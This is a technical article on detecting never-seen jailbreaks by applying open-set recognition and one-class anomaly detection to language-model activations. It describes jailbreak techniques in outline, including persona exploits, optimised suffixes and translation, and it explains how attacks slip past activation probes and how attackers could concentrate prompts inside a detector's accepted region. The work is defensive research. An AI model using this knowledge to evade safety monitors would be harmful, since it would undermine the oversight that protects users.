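# Open-set recognition for detecting never-seen jailbreaks in model activations

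## Why unseen jailbreaks are an open-set problem

Open-set recognition is the part of machine learning that deals with classifiers that should reject inputs belonging to none of their training classes, instead of forcing them into a familiar class. The problem was formalised in computer vision, where a deployed recogniser encounters many objects that were not in its training set. It matters for the security of large language models because attackers keep inventing methods that did not exist when a detector's training data was collected.

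A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce harmful output that its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks have two parts, called the exploit and the payload in *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). The payload is the harmful request. The exploit is the part that gets the request past the model's training, for instance a long instruction to act as ChatGPT with a "Developer Mode" switched on. Such an exploit works with many payloads, so people post it online and others copy it. Other exploits look nothing like it. Some append a string of near-gibberish found by a search algorithm, some translate the request into Zulu, and some break it into pieces that look harmless individually. An unseen attack is a jailbreak of a type absent from all the data used to build a detector, including the data used to set its alarm threshold.

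### How a detector reads activations

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) describes the early layers as capturing local syntax and the deeper ones as capturing meaning. The paper's working hypothesis is that jailbreaks produce detectable patterns in the activations, whatever the model then answers. If so, the pattern may remain even when an attacker rewords the prompt.

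The usual detector runs the prompt through the model and keeps one vector, h, from the last token of the prompt at a middle or later layer. It uses the last token because each token's vector can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last one can reflect the whole prompt. The detector then computes a single score from h. In the simplest design, a linear probe, the score is a weighted sum, s(h) = w·h + b, whose weights w and constant b are fitted to labelled examples of benign and malicious prompts. If s(h) exceeds a threshold τ, the detector flags the prompt. To choose τ, the builders score a set of benign prompts and take the value that only a small share of them, say 1%, exceed.

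A probe's accuracy on unfamiliar data depends on which layer and token it reads. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested several layers of Llama-3.1-8B on datasets kept out of training. Average accuracy was about 72% at layers 19 and 23 and about 82% at layers 27 and 31. No setting was best on every dataset. At layer 31, the probe caught 43% of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, when it read the last token of the user's message, and 65% when it read the final token of the chat template, a few positions later. On a collection of email-borne attacks, it caught 71% from the user's last token and 29% from the template's final token.

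### Closed sets, open sets and the data behind each method

A linear probe is a closed-set classifier. Its flat boundary divides activation space in two, so it classifies every possible vector as either benign or an attack. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a general fault of closed-set methods. They divide the entire space among the known classes, including regions with no training examples, and so assign inputs from a new class to a known one, often with high confidence. A linear probe's confidence grows with a vector's distance from the boundary, so an unusual input far enough out on the benign side scores as more confidently benign than any real benign prompt.

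Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, formalised the open-set problem, in which knowledge of the world is incomplete at training time and unknown classes can appear during testing. The classifier must sort inputs from known classes correctly and reject the rest. Boult et al. argue in *Learning and the Unknown* that "uncertain is not unknown", so rejecting only the inputs a classifier is unsure about can miss unknown inputs that do not look uncertain.

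*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) gives the standard definitions of three kinds of class. Known classes have labelled training examples, such as benign prompts for a jailbreak detector. Known examples of "other" are labelled negatives that need not form a coherent class, such as a set of collected jailbreaks. Classes never seen have no training examples, and unseen attacks belong here. Success on collected jailbreaks is weak evidence of success on unseen ones. According to *LORD* (2023), in open-set recognition in general, new examples of the known "other" resemble those in the training set and are easier to identify, whereas classes never seen can lie anywhere in feature space.

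In object recognition, a system should reject anything unknown. A jailbreak detector that did the same would be a nuisance, because new kinds of harmless prompts arrive all the time in chat traffic. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish semantic shift, where a new class appears, from covariate shift, where a familiar class looks different. On that reading, an unseen attack is a semantic shift and a new kind of harmless prompt is a covariate shift. A detector that measures only distance from its training data will flag both.

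Several families of method compete for the job, and the data they use is the clearest way to tell them apart.

| Method | Data used to build it | Task on a new input |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Labelled benign prompts and known jailbreaks | Assign it to one of the two classes |
| One-class detector | Benign prompts, with few or no outliers | Flag it if it departs from them |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled examples of the known classes, usually several | Name its class, or reject it |
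| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Known classes and, in some methods, a collection of outliers | Decide whether it comes from the training distribution |

The last two rows overlap a good deal. Yang and colleagues argue that the two fields address the same underlying problem. They attribute the difference in data to theory, since open-set researchers want a guaranteed bound on the risk from unknown inputs and so discourage extra outliers in training. OOD researchers more readily accept outlier exposure, which means training on example outliers in the hope that the detector will reject other outliers too, and they often get better results with it.

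### What the scores measure

The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that a detector flags, and recall is the share of attacks that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented scores below, for 100 benign prompts and 10 attacks, show how a detector can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

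| Score | Benign prompts | Attacks | False positive rate with the threshold just below this score | Recall at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 9 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 95 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Pairing each of the ten attacks with each of the 100 benign prompts gives 1,000 pairs. The top attack outscores all 100 benign prompts and each of the other nine outscores 95, so the attack scores higher in 955 pairs and the AUROC is 0.955. Yet at a 1% false positive rate, the detector catches only the top attack, because the threshold must exceed the scores of at least 99 benign prompts. The five benign prompts that outscore the other nine attacks lower the AUROC only slightly, because it averages over all benign prompts.

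Operators care about performance at low false positive rates because benign prompts far outnumber attacks. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will produce 9,990 false alarms per million prompts and at most 1,000 correct detections.

Real detectors behave much like the invented one. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read model internals on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. The detector with the best mean AUROC, 0.962, caught 17.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and none of the four exceeded 41.6% on any model. The most extreme case is SAA, a family of attacks that add an optimised suffix to the request. On Llama-2, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA but caught only 11.4% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%. At a rate of 7.6% it caught all of them,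 because the attacks it had missed scored just below the earlier threshold.

### Leaving one attack type out

Nobody can test a detector on attacks that do not exist yet, so researchers treat known types of jailbreak as if they were new. They remove every example of one type from the training data, train the detector on the rest, and measure its recall on the type they removed. They then repeat this for each type. Open-set researchers have long done the same with images, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and treating the other four as unknown.

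*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to five jailbreak types. Its text classifier, built on the older and smaller language model BERT, reads the prompt and not the target model's activations. AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on every held-out type. Recall was 100% for prompts that tell the model it is a superior version of itself and for prompts that invoke an administrator mode, 96% for role play and for simulated jailbreaking, and 92% for ethical appeals, which argue that breaking the rules is the moral thing to do. With no type held out, recall was about 98%.

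These figures call for caution because three of the five types belong to one group, privilege escalation. When one of them was held out, the two related types stayed in the training set. Hawkins and colleagues credit the near-perfect results to those related types, and they note that ethical appeal, the most distinct type, had the largest drop. Some examples of a held-out type may also have stayed in the training set under the wrong label, because most of the type labels came from classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80%.

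The same doubt applies to other near-perfect scores. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports 99.98% mean recall and no false positives on held-out families of attacks that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. However, all four families share that goal, and the benign test prompts come from the same pool as the benign training prompts, which makes both the attacks and the benign prompts easier to classify.

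Fomin measured how much a probe's score can depend on training and testing on the same datasets. The study pooled 18 datasets of benign and malicious prompts and fitted linear probes to activations. Under ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and test, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When whole datasets were left out of training, it fell to 0.912, and across four models the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. This may be partly because activations carry a strong signal of where a prompt came from. A simple classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 89% of the time. Many of the datasets are wholly benign or wholly malicious, so a probe can infer a prompt's label from its source.

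Holding out one dataset may still leave similar ones in training. When Fomin held out the whole category of plain harmful requests, instead of one dataset at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The category's two datasets lie close together in activation space, so training on one had improved accuracy on the other. For jailbreaks, the same change lowered accuracy by only one point, from 70.8% to 69.8%. How much a leave-one-out score overstates accuracy on unseen types therefore depends on how similar the types are, and the score means little without a description of what stayed in training.

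A stricter test excludes every jailbreak family from training. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts, with none of the twelve test families among them. On Llama-3, at a nominal 5% false positive rate, the probe caught 68.3% of attacks on average but no SAA prompts. A related experiment with another of their detectors, also on Llama-3, traced such misses to the SAA suffix. That detector caught 96.9% of 850 different harmful requests without the suffix, but only 0.7% of the same requests in SAA form.

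### Attacks that arrive later

Training a detector on earlier jailbreaks and testing it on later ones is a more natural test than any artificial split. Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and ran it unchanged on the rest. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall over the whole period was 95.8%. The detector was a fine-tuned language model that classifies the prompt text, so these numbers do not carry over directly to activation probes, but probes face the same drift in attacks.

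Weekly retraining brought that figure to 99.7% without new human labels. The detector labelled each week's prompts itself and trained on those labels, which worked as well as labelling everything by hand. Piet and colleagues attribute this success to slow drift, but the slow drift is partly a result of how their dataset was built. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 exploits on one website, weighted by popularity, so popular exploits recur in later months.

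But the retrained detector missed most attacks of a wholly new kind. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts generated with GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attack methods absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that drew harmful output from the model, it caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. Self-training cannot fix this, because a detector that labels new attacks as benign then trains on those wrong labels. A second system caught 79% and 51%, respectively. It tests what a prompt does rather than what it looks like, by stripping out the payload, attaching ten known harmful requests to the remaining exploit and counting how many kinds of harm the model then produces. This requires extra runs of a language model for each suspicious prompt, and it works only if the model gives a harmful response.

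All these recall figures come from attacks that were already known when the detectors were tested. They don't show how well a detector will catch a new method, because a detector with 92% recall on one held-out type could have 10% on another. The question is therefore which guarantees about unseen attacks can be proved, and under what assumptions. Some assumption is necessary because any detector that lets benign prompts through must accept some region of activation space, and an attack whose activations fall inside that region will also get through. Boult et al. report that open-set algorithms "provably bound the risk from unknown classes" but judge current techniques insufficient for deep networks. Whether these two claims are consistent depends on what the bound measures.

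## Open-space risk and what bounding it proves

The bound that Boult et al. refer to is on open-space risk, a quantity Scheirer and colleagues introduced in 2013. They reasoned that a classifier has no good basis for giving a known label to a point far from all its training examples, so it should give known labels to as little of that space as possible. For a jailbreak detector, the known label is "benign", so the detector takes this risk whenever it accepts activations unlike those of any benign training prompt.

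### The definition

Scheirer and colleagues described open space only as the space far from known data. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open World Recognition*, put a number on "far". Draw a ball of radius r around every training example of the accepted class, and one very large ball, S, that contains them all. Open space, O, is everything in S outside the small balls. Let f(h) be 1 if the detector accepts the activation h as benign and 0 if it flags it. Open-space risk is then

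R_O(f) = ∫_O f(h) dh ÷ ∫_S f(h) dh.

The integral over S is the volume of the accepted region, and the integral over O is the volume of the part in open space. If a detector accepts a region of volume 10, of which 4 lies outside the small balls, its open-space risk is 0.4.

A detector could reduce open-space risk to zero by flagging everything except its own training examples. Scheirer and colleagues therefore choose the f that minimises R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where the empirical risk R_E measures errors on the training data and λ sets how much those errors count.

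The definition uses volume because Scheirer and colleagues assume that, with no information about what lies in open space, all labels are equally likely at every point there. The risk therefore grows in proportion to volume. They need the large ball because a uniform probability cannot extend over infinite space. They call the formula "only one theoretical possibility" and note that a version with class probabilities or costs would need further assumptions about the unknown classes.

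They also proposed a measure called openness, which compares the number of classes in training with the number in testing. It is 0 when the two match and approaches 1 as the number of unseen classes grows. Geng and colleagues showed that the original formula can give negative values and replaced it with 1 − √(2a/(a + b)), for a training classes and b testing classes. For example, if a detector is trained on benign prompts and four types of jailbreak, then tested on those five classes and one new type, openness is 1 − √(10/11), or about 0.05. Openness can't be calculated for live traffic, because nobody knows how many new types of attack will appear.

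### From half-spaces to closed regions

A linear probe is close to the worst case, because it accepts half of activation space. Scheirer and colleagues approximate its open-space risk as 1 − (r/R)^d. Here r is the radius of a ball around all the training data, R is the radius of S, and d is the number of dimensions. If R is only twice r, the risk is 0.75 in two dimensions. In the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama-3.1-8B activation, it is so close to 1 that its first 1,000 decimal places are all 9s.

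The 1-vs-set machine reduces open-space risk by adding a second boundary parallel to the first and accepting only the slab between them. A probe built this way would flag prompts that score unusually low as well as those that score high. Training starts with the two boundaries touching the outermost examples of the accepted class, then moves them to balance training errors against a penalty on the slab's thickness. If t is the thickness divided by the spread of the accepted examples, the main part of the penalty is t + 1/t, which is smallest when t = 1.

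Scheirer and colleagues assign the slab zero open-space risk because its share of the volume of S approaches zero as S grows. But the denominator in their ratio is the accepted volume, not the volume of S. Nearly all of a long slab lies far from the data, so this ratio tends to 1. Geng and colleagues also object that the accepted region remains unbounded. A slab limits one direction in activation space and leaves the other 4,095 free, so an attack can shift activations any distance along those directions and still be accepted.

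Scheirer, Jain and Boult bounded the region in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014). In their compact abating probability (CAP) models, the probability of belonging to a known class abates, or falls, as a point moves away from known data. Jang and Kim state the condition formally in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020). For every point h, there must be a training example h* such that A(h) ≤ Ψ(d(h, h*)), where A is the model's score, d is distance and Ψ is a function that decreases towards zero.

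Suppose the detector accepts h when A(h) is at least τ. Then Ψ(d(h, h*)) is also at least τ, so h is no farther from h* than the distance at which Ψ falls to τ. Every accepted point therefore lies in a ball of that radius around some training example, and the accepted volume is finite. If the radius is no larger than r, no accepted point lies in open space and the risk is zero. For example, if the score is e^(−d), where d is the distance to the nearest benign training example, a threshold of 0.1 accepts points up to about 2.3 away, and a threshold of 0.37 accepts points up to about 1 away.

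Bendale and Boult extend the result to weighted sums of CAP models and prove that some threshold keeps the risk below any chosen level. They concede that the zero-risk threshold may leave "minimal or no generalization ability". This is a serious problem in high dimensions. The distance between two independent draws from a 256-dimensional standard Gaussian is about 22.6, and rarely differs from that by more than a few units. If benign activations followed that distribution, a detector that accepted only points within 15 units of one of a million training prompts would flag nearly every new benign prompt. Real activations are more clustered, but there is still a tradeoff between low risk and few false positives.

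Another of their theorems covers detectors that first compress the data with a linear projection. Limiting risk in the compressed space also limits it in the original space, although the risk there can grow exponentially with the number of dropped dimensions. This is because a ball in the compressed space corresponds to a long cylinder in the original, and the detector accepts every point in that cylinder, however far it lies along the dropped dimensions.

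### Fitting the tail

These theorems guarantee that a suitable threshold exists but don't help to find one that real benign prompts will pass. To find one, many open-set methods use extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) starts from the theory's central result, the Fisher–Tippett theorem. By this theorem, if the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws from one distribution has a limiting distribution, that limit belongs to one of three families. One can therefore fit a curve from the right family, usually the Weibull, to the largest distances in the training data without modelling the rest.

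*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) introduced OpenMax, the best-known method of this kind. OpenMax works on the vector of class scores that an image classifier computes just before converting them to probabilities. For each class, it averages the vectors of the correctly classified training images, measures each image's distance from that average, and fits a Weibull curve to the largest distances (20 in the paper's experiments). For a new image, the curve converts distance from the average into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class. OpenMax reduces the scores of the top few classes accordingly and gives the amount removed to an extra class called "unknown". It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low. A jailbreak detector with one known class could fit the curve to benign activations and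 flag any prompt with a high outlier probability.

Because the outlier probability rises steadily with distance, the CAP theorems apply, and OpenMax limits open-space risk in the space of score vectors. But the Weibull curve describes only how far known examples are from their average, so an outlier probability of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the input is an attack. Geng and colleagues add that extreme-value theory gives no principled way to choose how many of the largest distances to fit.

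For each example of the accepted class, Rudd and colleagues fit a Weibull curve to half the distances to the nearest known negatives, which are examples of other classes. The probability that a new point belongs with that example is then e^(−(d/λ)^κ), where d is the distance from the point to the example, and λ and κ are the fitted scale and shape. Applied to jailbreak detection, this method uses the known attacks to set how far the benign region extends. Suppose the nearest known jailbreaks lie about 10 units from a benign activation and the fit gives λ = 5 and κ = 4. A new point 8 units away has a probability of about 0.001 of belonging with that activation, but an unseen attack 2 units away has a probability of 0.97.

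OpenMax and related methods beat the standard image classifiers of their day. Newer methods have since outperformed them, but the older ones still matter for activations because they guarantee bounded open-space risk.

### From volume to missed attacks

Bounding open-space risk limits a volume of activation space, but an operator wants to limit the share of attacks that the detector misses. Inferring the second limit from the first requires another assumption. This is how Boult et al. can describe the risk from unknown classes as provably bounded and still find current techniques insufficient for deep networks.

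Let q be the probability density of an unseen type of attack in activation space, and let V be the volume of accepted open space. The probability that an attack of this type lands in accepted open space is the integral of q over that region. If q never exceeds some value M, this probability is at most M × V.

A builder could in principle estimate V, which is R_O multiplied by the total accepted volume. M is a property of attacks that nobody has seen, and the definition of open-space risk does not determine it. The indifference assumption would determine M, because it spreads attacks evenly over S. Under that assumption, if S has a volume of 1 and V is 0.001, then M is 1 and at most one attack in a thousand gets through open space.

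Attackers have no reason to spread their attempts evenly. An attacker who tries many prompts and keeps those that work will end up with prompts inside the accepted region. If all attacks fall evenly within that region of volume 0.001, M is 1,000 and M × V is 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Copying probably concentrates attacks too, since prompts that share a popular exploit may well produce similar activations.

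The bound also doesn't cover attacks that land close to the training data. A detector's miss rate is the probability that an attack lands in accepted open space plus the probability that it lands in the accepted region near benign examples. When R_O is zero, the first probability is zero, but the second can still be as high as 100%. Bendale and Boult acknowledge this weakness in OpenMax. If someone alters a picture of a hammerhead so that the network classifies it as a great white shark, a closely related class, the score vector stays near that class's average and OpenMax accepts it. Feature collapse, in which a network gives different inputs nearly identical activations, may cause such misses in language models without any deliberate effort by the attacker.

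### The effect of dimension

The ratio becomes uninformative in high dimensions, even as a description of volume. Suppose benign training data fill a ball of radius 1 and the detector accepts everything within radius 1.1. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the training ball occupies 1/1.1^d of the accepted volume and R_O = 1 − 1/1.1^d. The table compares this detector with a much more permissive one that accepts everything within radius 2.

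| Dimensions | Open-space risk, radius 1.1 | Open-space risk, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.991 | 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 256 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 − 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸ |

In two dimensions, the ratio differs clearly between the cautious detector and the permissive one. In 256 dimensions, both risks are within one part in a billion of 1, although the permissive detector accepts about 10⁶⁶ times as much volume. If a procedure minimised R_O + λR_E, its choice between the two would therefore depend almost entirely on their errors on the training data.

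To keep the risk at 0.17 in 256 dimensions, the detector would have to stop at a radius of 1.0007. Benign prompts are likely to vary by much more than 0.07%. For a standard Gaussian in 256 dimensions, for example, distances from the mean typically vary by about 4%. A detector that leaves room for ordinary variation will therefore have an open-space risk close to 1, as will one that leaves far too much room.

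### The choice of coordinates

The ratio also depends on the coordinates used for the activations. A point in 256 dimensions can be described by 256 ordinary (Cartesian) coordinates or, equally well, by its distance from the centre and 255 angles. The detector makes the same decisions either way, but its open-space risk changes. In distance-and-angle coordinates, the training region runs from 0 to 1 along the distance axis and the accepted region runs from 0 to 1.1, with every angle allowed in both. Volume computed in these coordinates gives a risk of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, in any number of dimensions, whereas volume computed in the 256 Cartesian coordinates gives a risk of almost exactly 1.

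Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use this change of coordinates against a related family of detectors, which flag inputs of low probability density. If an invertible function g maps each point x to new coordinates, the new density is

p_new(g(x)) = p(x) ÷ |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of g's partial derivatives and |det J(x)| is the factor by which g stretches volume near x. Density falls where g spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. An invertible linear map has the same stretching factor everywhere, so it preserves ratios of volumes and the ranking of points by density. A nonlinear map need not preserve either. In Cartesian coordinates, a standard Gaussian in 256 dimensions is densest at its centre. In distance-and-angle coordinates, its density is zero at the centre and highest at a distance of about 16.

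Le Lan and Dinh take the argument further by showing that an invertible map can make a distribution uniform. For a single variable, the map replaces each value with its percentile. Under mild conditions, a similar map exists in any number of dimensions. Every point then has the same density, so no density threshold can separate normal points from anomalies. They also construct maps that change only one coordinate but can give each point any chosen density, even reversing the original ranking. These results hold even when the density is known perfectly, so more data would not help.

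The bound M × V has the same defect. A nonlinear change of coordinates alters the maximum density and the accepted volume, and generally their product, but not the probability that an attack gets through. This matters for language models because each layer applies a nonlinear transformation to the previous layer's output. A detector builder can compute open-space risk at layer 20 or layer 21, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

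Open-set researchers reply that they choose the space because distance in it reflects similarity. Bendale and Boult point out that the 2013 definition specifies neither the distance measure nor the space, and argue for measuring risk in a network's learned features instead of in pixels. They chose class scores because the scores of related classes rise together. A picture of a great white shark also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs, so nearby score vectors tend to belong to similar images.

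Feng, Pasquali and colleagues (2024) learn the distance from labelled data in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*. They train a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees, and fit a Mahalanobis distance to the way the forest groups examples. This distance weights some directions more than others. They don't use the forest's own similarity scores directly, because points in an unbounded region can all have the same similarity to the training data. Jang and Kim define open space through a network's output, as the accepted points that score below every training example by some margin. Under that definition, a point isn't in open space if the network scores it highly enough, however far it is from the data.

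The reply is reasonable but limited. Le Lan and Dinh accept that a representation can carry useful prior knowledge, and mainly object that such assumptions stay implicit. But if the guarantee depends on the choice of space, it is only as good as the assumption that unseen attacks land far from benign prompts in that space. The argument for using class scores was specific to images. A language model's layers are trained mainly to predict text, which does not ensure that distance between activations separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Using known jailbreaks to learn the distance measure does not remove the problem, because the measure then emphasises the directions that distinguish those jailbreaks, and a new attack may differ from benign prompts along a direction it almost ignores. Only experiments on activations can show how often the assumption holds.

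## One-class detectors on activations

A one-class detector learns from benign inputs alone, so its builder doesn't have to guess what the next attack will look like. But it works only if attacks produce activations unlike those of benign prompts.

### From benign prompts to a score

To build a one-class detector, a developer stores the activations of, say, 10,000 benign prompts and fits a score to 8,000 of them, so that the score is low where benign activations are common and high elsewhere. The developer sets the threshold with the other 2,000, because a fitted score tends to be lower on the activations it was fitted to than on new benign ones. The methods below use different scores, and each score assumes something about the shape of the benign data.

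Support vector data description draws the smallest ball that holds the benign activations. A few odd prompts could inflate the ball, so the method lets some fall outside at a cost. It chooses the centre c and radius R that minimise

R² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, ‖hᵢ − c‖² − R²),

where n is the number of benign activations and ν limits the share left outside. The score of a new activation is ‖h − c‖² − R², which is positive outside the ball. The method assumes that benign activations fill a roughly round region and, as *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) puts it, that samples outside the ball do not belong to the class. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) derives the preference for a small ball from the assumption that anomalies are spread uniformly. Open-space risk rests on the same assumption, and attackers have no more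 reason to respect it here.

The one-class SVM uses a plane instead of a ball. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) describes it as separating most of the data from the origin, after a kernel has mapped the data into another space. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two points, commonly k(h, h′) = exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²). The score is

ρ − Σ αᵢ k(hᵢ, h),

where fitting determines the offset ρ and the weights αᵢ. With this kernel, every mapped point lies at distance 1 from the origin, and on such a sphere a plane and a ball cut off the same regions, so the two methods draw the same boundary. They assume that benign prompts resemble other benign prompts at the scale set by γ. If γ is too large, the accepted region shrinks to islands around the training examples and new benign prompts fall between them. Far from all the examples every similarity approaches zero,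 so the accepted region is bounded, as in the CAP models of Scheirer, Jain and Boult. A linear kernel would give an unbounded half-space.

The Gaussian fit replaces the ball with an ellipsoid. It estimates the mean μ of the benign activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

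and the assumption is that benign activations form one Gaussian cloud. When the data have several classes, the usual method, which *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) sets out, gives each class its own mean, shares one covariance among them and measures distance to the nearest mean.

Suppose benign activations had only two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. They would then form a narrow ellipse, with variance 1.9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.1 perpendicular to it.

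| Activation | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Share of benign activations farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | √8 ≈ 2.83 | √(8/1.9) ≈ 2.05 | 12% |
| (1, −1) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √(2/0.1) ≈ 4.47 | 0.005% |

The point (1, −1) is half as far from the mean as (2, 2) in ordinary distance but more than twice as far in scaled distance. Each of its entries is only one standard deviation from the mean, but the combination is unusual because the two entries nearly always rise and fall together.

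Mahalanobis distance can separate safe from toxic text much better than ordinary distance from the mean. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, using a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a single vector. Ordinary distance gave an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944.

### Thousands of dimensions, few examples

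The covariance matrix of a 4,096-entry activation has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a few hundred benign prompts cannot determine them. For example, 500 activations vary in at most 499 directions around their mean. The estimated variance in the other 3,597 directions is zero, so Σ⁻¹ doesn't exist, because computing it would mean dividing by zero. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, ignores those directions, so an attack's activation could move any distance along them without raising its score.

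Having slightly more examples than dimensions is not enough either. If every true variance were 1, the smallest variance estimated from 5,000 activations would be about 0.009. The detector would then weight ordinary benign variation in that direction more than 100 times too heavily. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) warns that the estimate is reliable only when examples far outnumber dimensions. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which studies requests to chatbots, found that detection with five training examples per class was poor when the covariance was estimated from only 60 examples.

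One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α (tr Σ̂ / d) I.

Here Σ̂ is the raw estimate, d is the number of dimensions, tr Σ̂ / d is the average variance and I is the identity matrix. If the average variance is 1 and α is 0.1, an estimated variance of 0 becomes 0.1, and one of 10 becomes 9.1. The inverse now exists, and it gives no direction unlimited weight. This adds some bias, since the detector becomes less sensitive in directions where benign activations really do vary little. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula that chooses α from the data by minimising the expected squared error. It is still used, for instance in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026).

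The other remedy is to use principal component analysis (PCA) to project the activations onto the directions in which they vary most. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) kept enough directions to preserve 99.5% of the information in an image network's features, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions. But the detector can miss an unseen attack that differs from benign prompts mainly along the dropped directions.

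### Neighbours and reconstruction

Nearest-neighbour detectors store the activations of benign prompts and score a new activation h by its distance to the k-th closest stored one, ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖. They don't assume that benign activations have a particular overall shape, so they can flag an activation that falls between two benign clusters, such as recipes and code. They do assume that the stored prompts cover every region where benign prompts occur, which is hard to achieve in high dimensions.

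*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces distances with ranks. Its detector, MTK, uses 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. The average is 5.5 if the ten closest prompts are all benign, and higher if any of them are malicious. The averages across layers form a sequence, and an anomaly detector fitted to the sequences of benign prompts flags unusual ones. MTK's mean AUROC across ten attacks on Llama-2-7B was 0.94.

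An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The developer trains the encoder f and decoder g on benign activations only, and the score is the reconstruction error,

‖h − g(f(h))‖².

Detecting attacks by an autoencoder's reconstruction error assumes that benign activations vary in a limited number of ways, which the network learns, and that attacks vary in others. PCA is the linear case, where the error is the squared length of the component the projection drops. A PCA detector flags movement along the dropped directions but accepts any movement along the kept ones, however large. Nonlinear autoencoders can have a similar weakness, because training on benign data doesn't prevent them from reconstructing some attacks well.

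### Systems built on these scores

Published jailbreak detectors rarely apply these scores to raw activations. Most first compute features meant to make harm easier to detect, and many use harmful material to compute them.

| System | What it reads | Part fitted to benign inputs alone | Harmful material used |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | Text and images, through an outside encoder | Autoencoder | A list of harmful concepts |
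| Learning to Detect | The target model's activations | Autoencoder | Plain unsafe questions |
| T3 | Text, through three outside encoders | Gaussian mixture or one-class SVM | None |
| MTK | The target model's activations | Anomaly detector on rank sequences | 800 malicious prompts |

Only T3 is strictly one-class, and it doesn't use the target model's activations. JailDAM isn't trained on harmful examples, but its features depend on a description of harm.

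*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) detects jailbreaks of models that accept images as well as text, where an attacker can hide a harmful request in a picture. GPT-4o wrote 40 short concepts for each category of harmful content, such as "phishing attempts" under privacy. CLIP, an encoder that places text and images in a shared space, converts each concept to a vector, which JailDAM stores. JailDAM then computes each new input's similarity to every concept and rescales the similarities to sum to 1. An autoencoder trained on safe inputs reconstructs this list, and JailDAM flags the input if the reconstruction error is large. A harmless request should produce a familiar pattern of similarities, even if its subject is new.

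JailDAM also changes its memory during use, replacing the least-used concept with the part of a new input that the closest concepts do not explain. The paper is inconsistent about when this happens. In its overview, low similarity to the memory triggers the change, but in its formula, the highest similarity must exceed a threshold.

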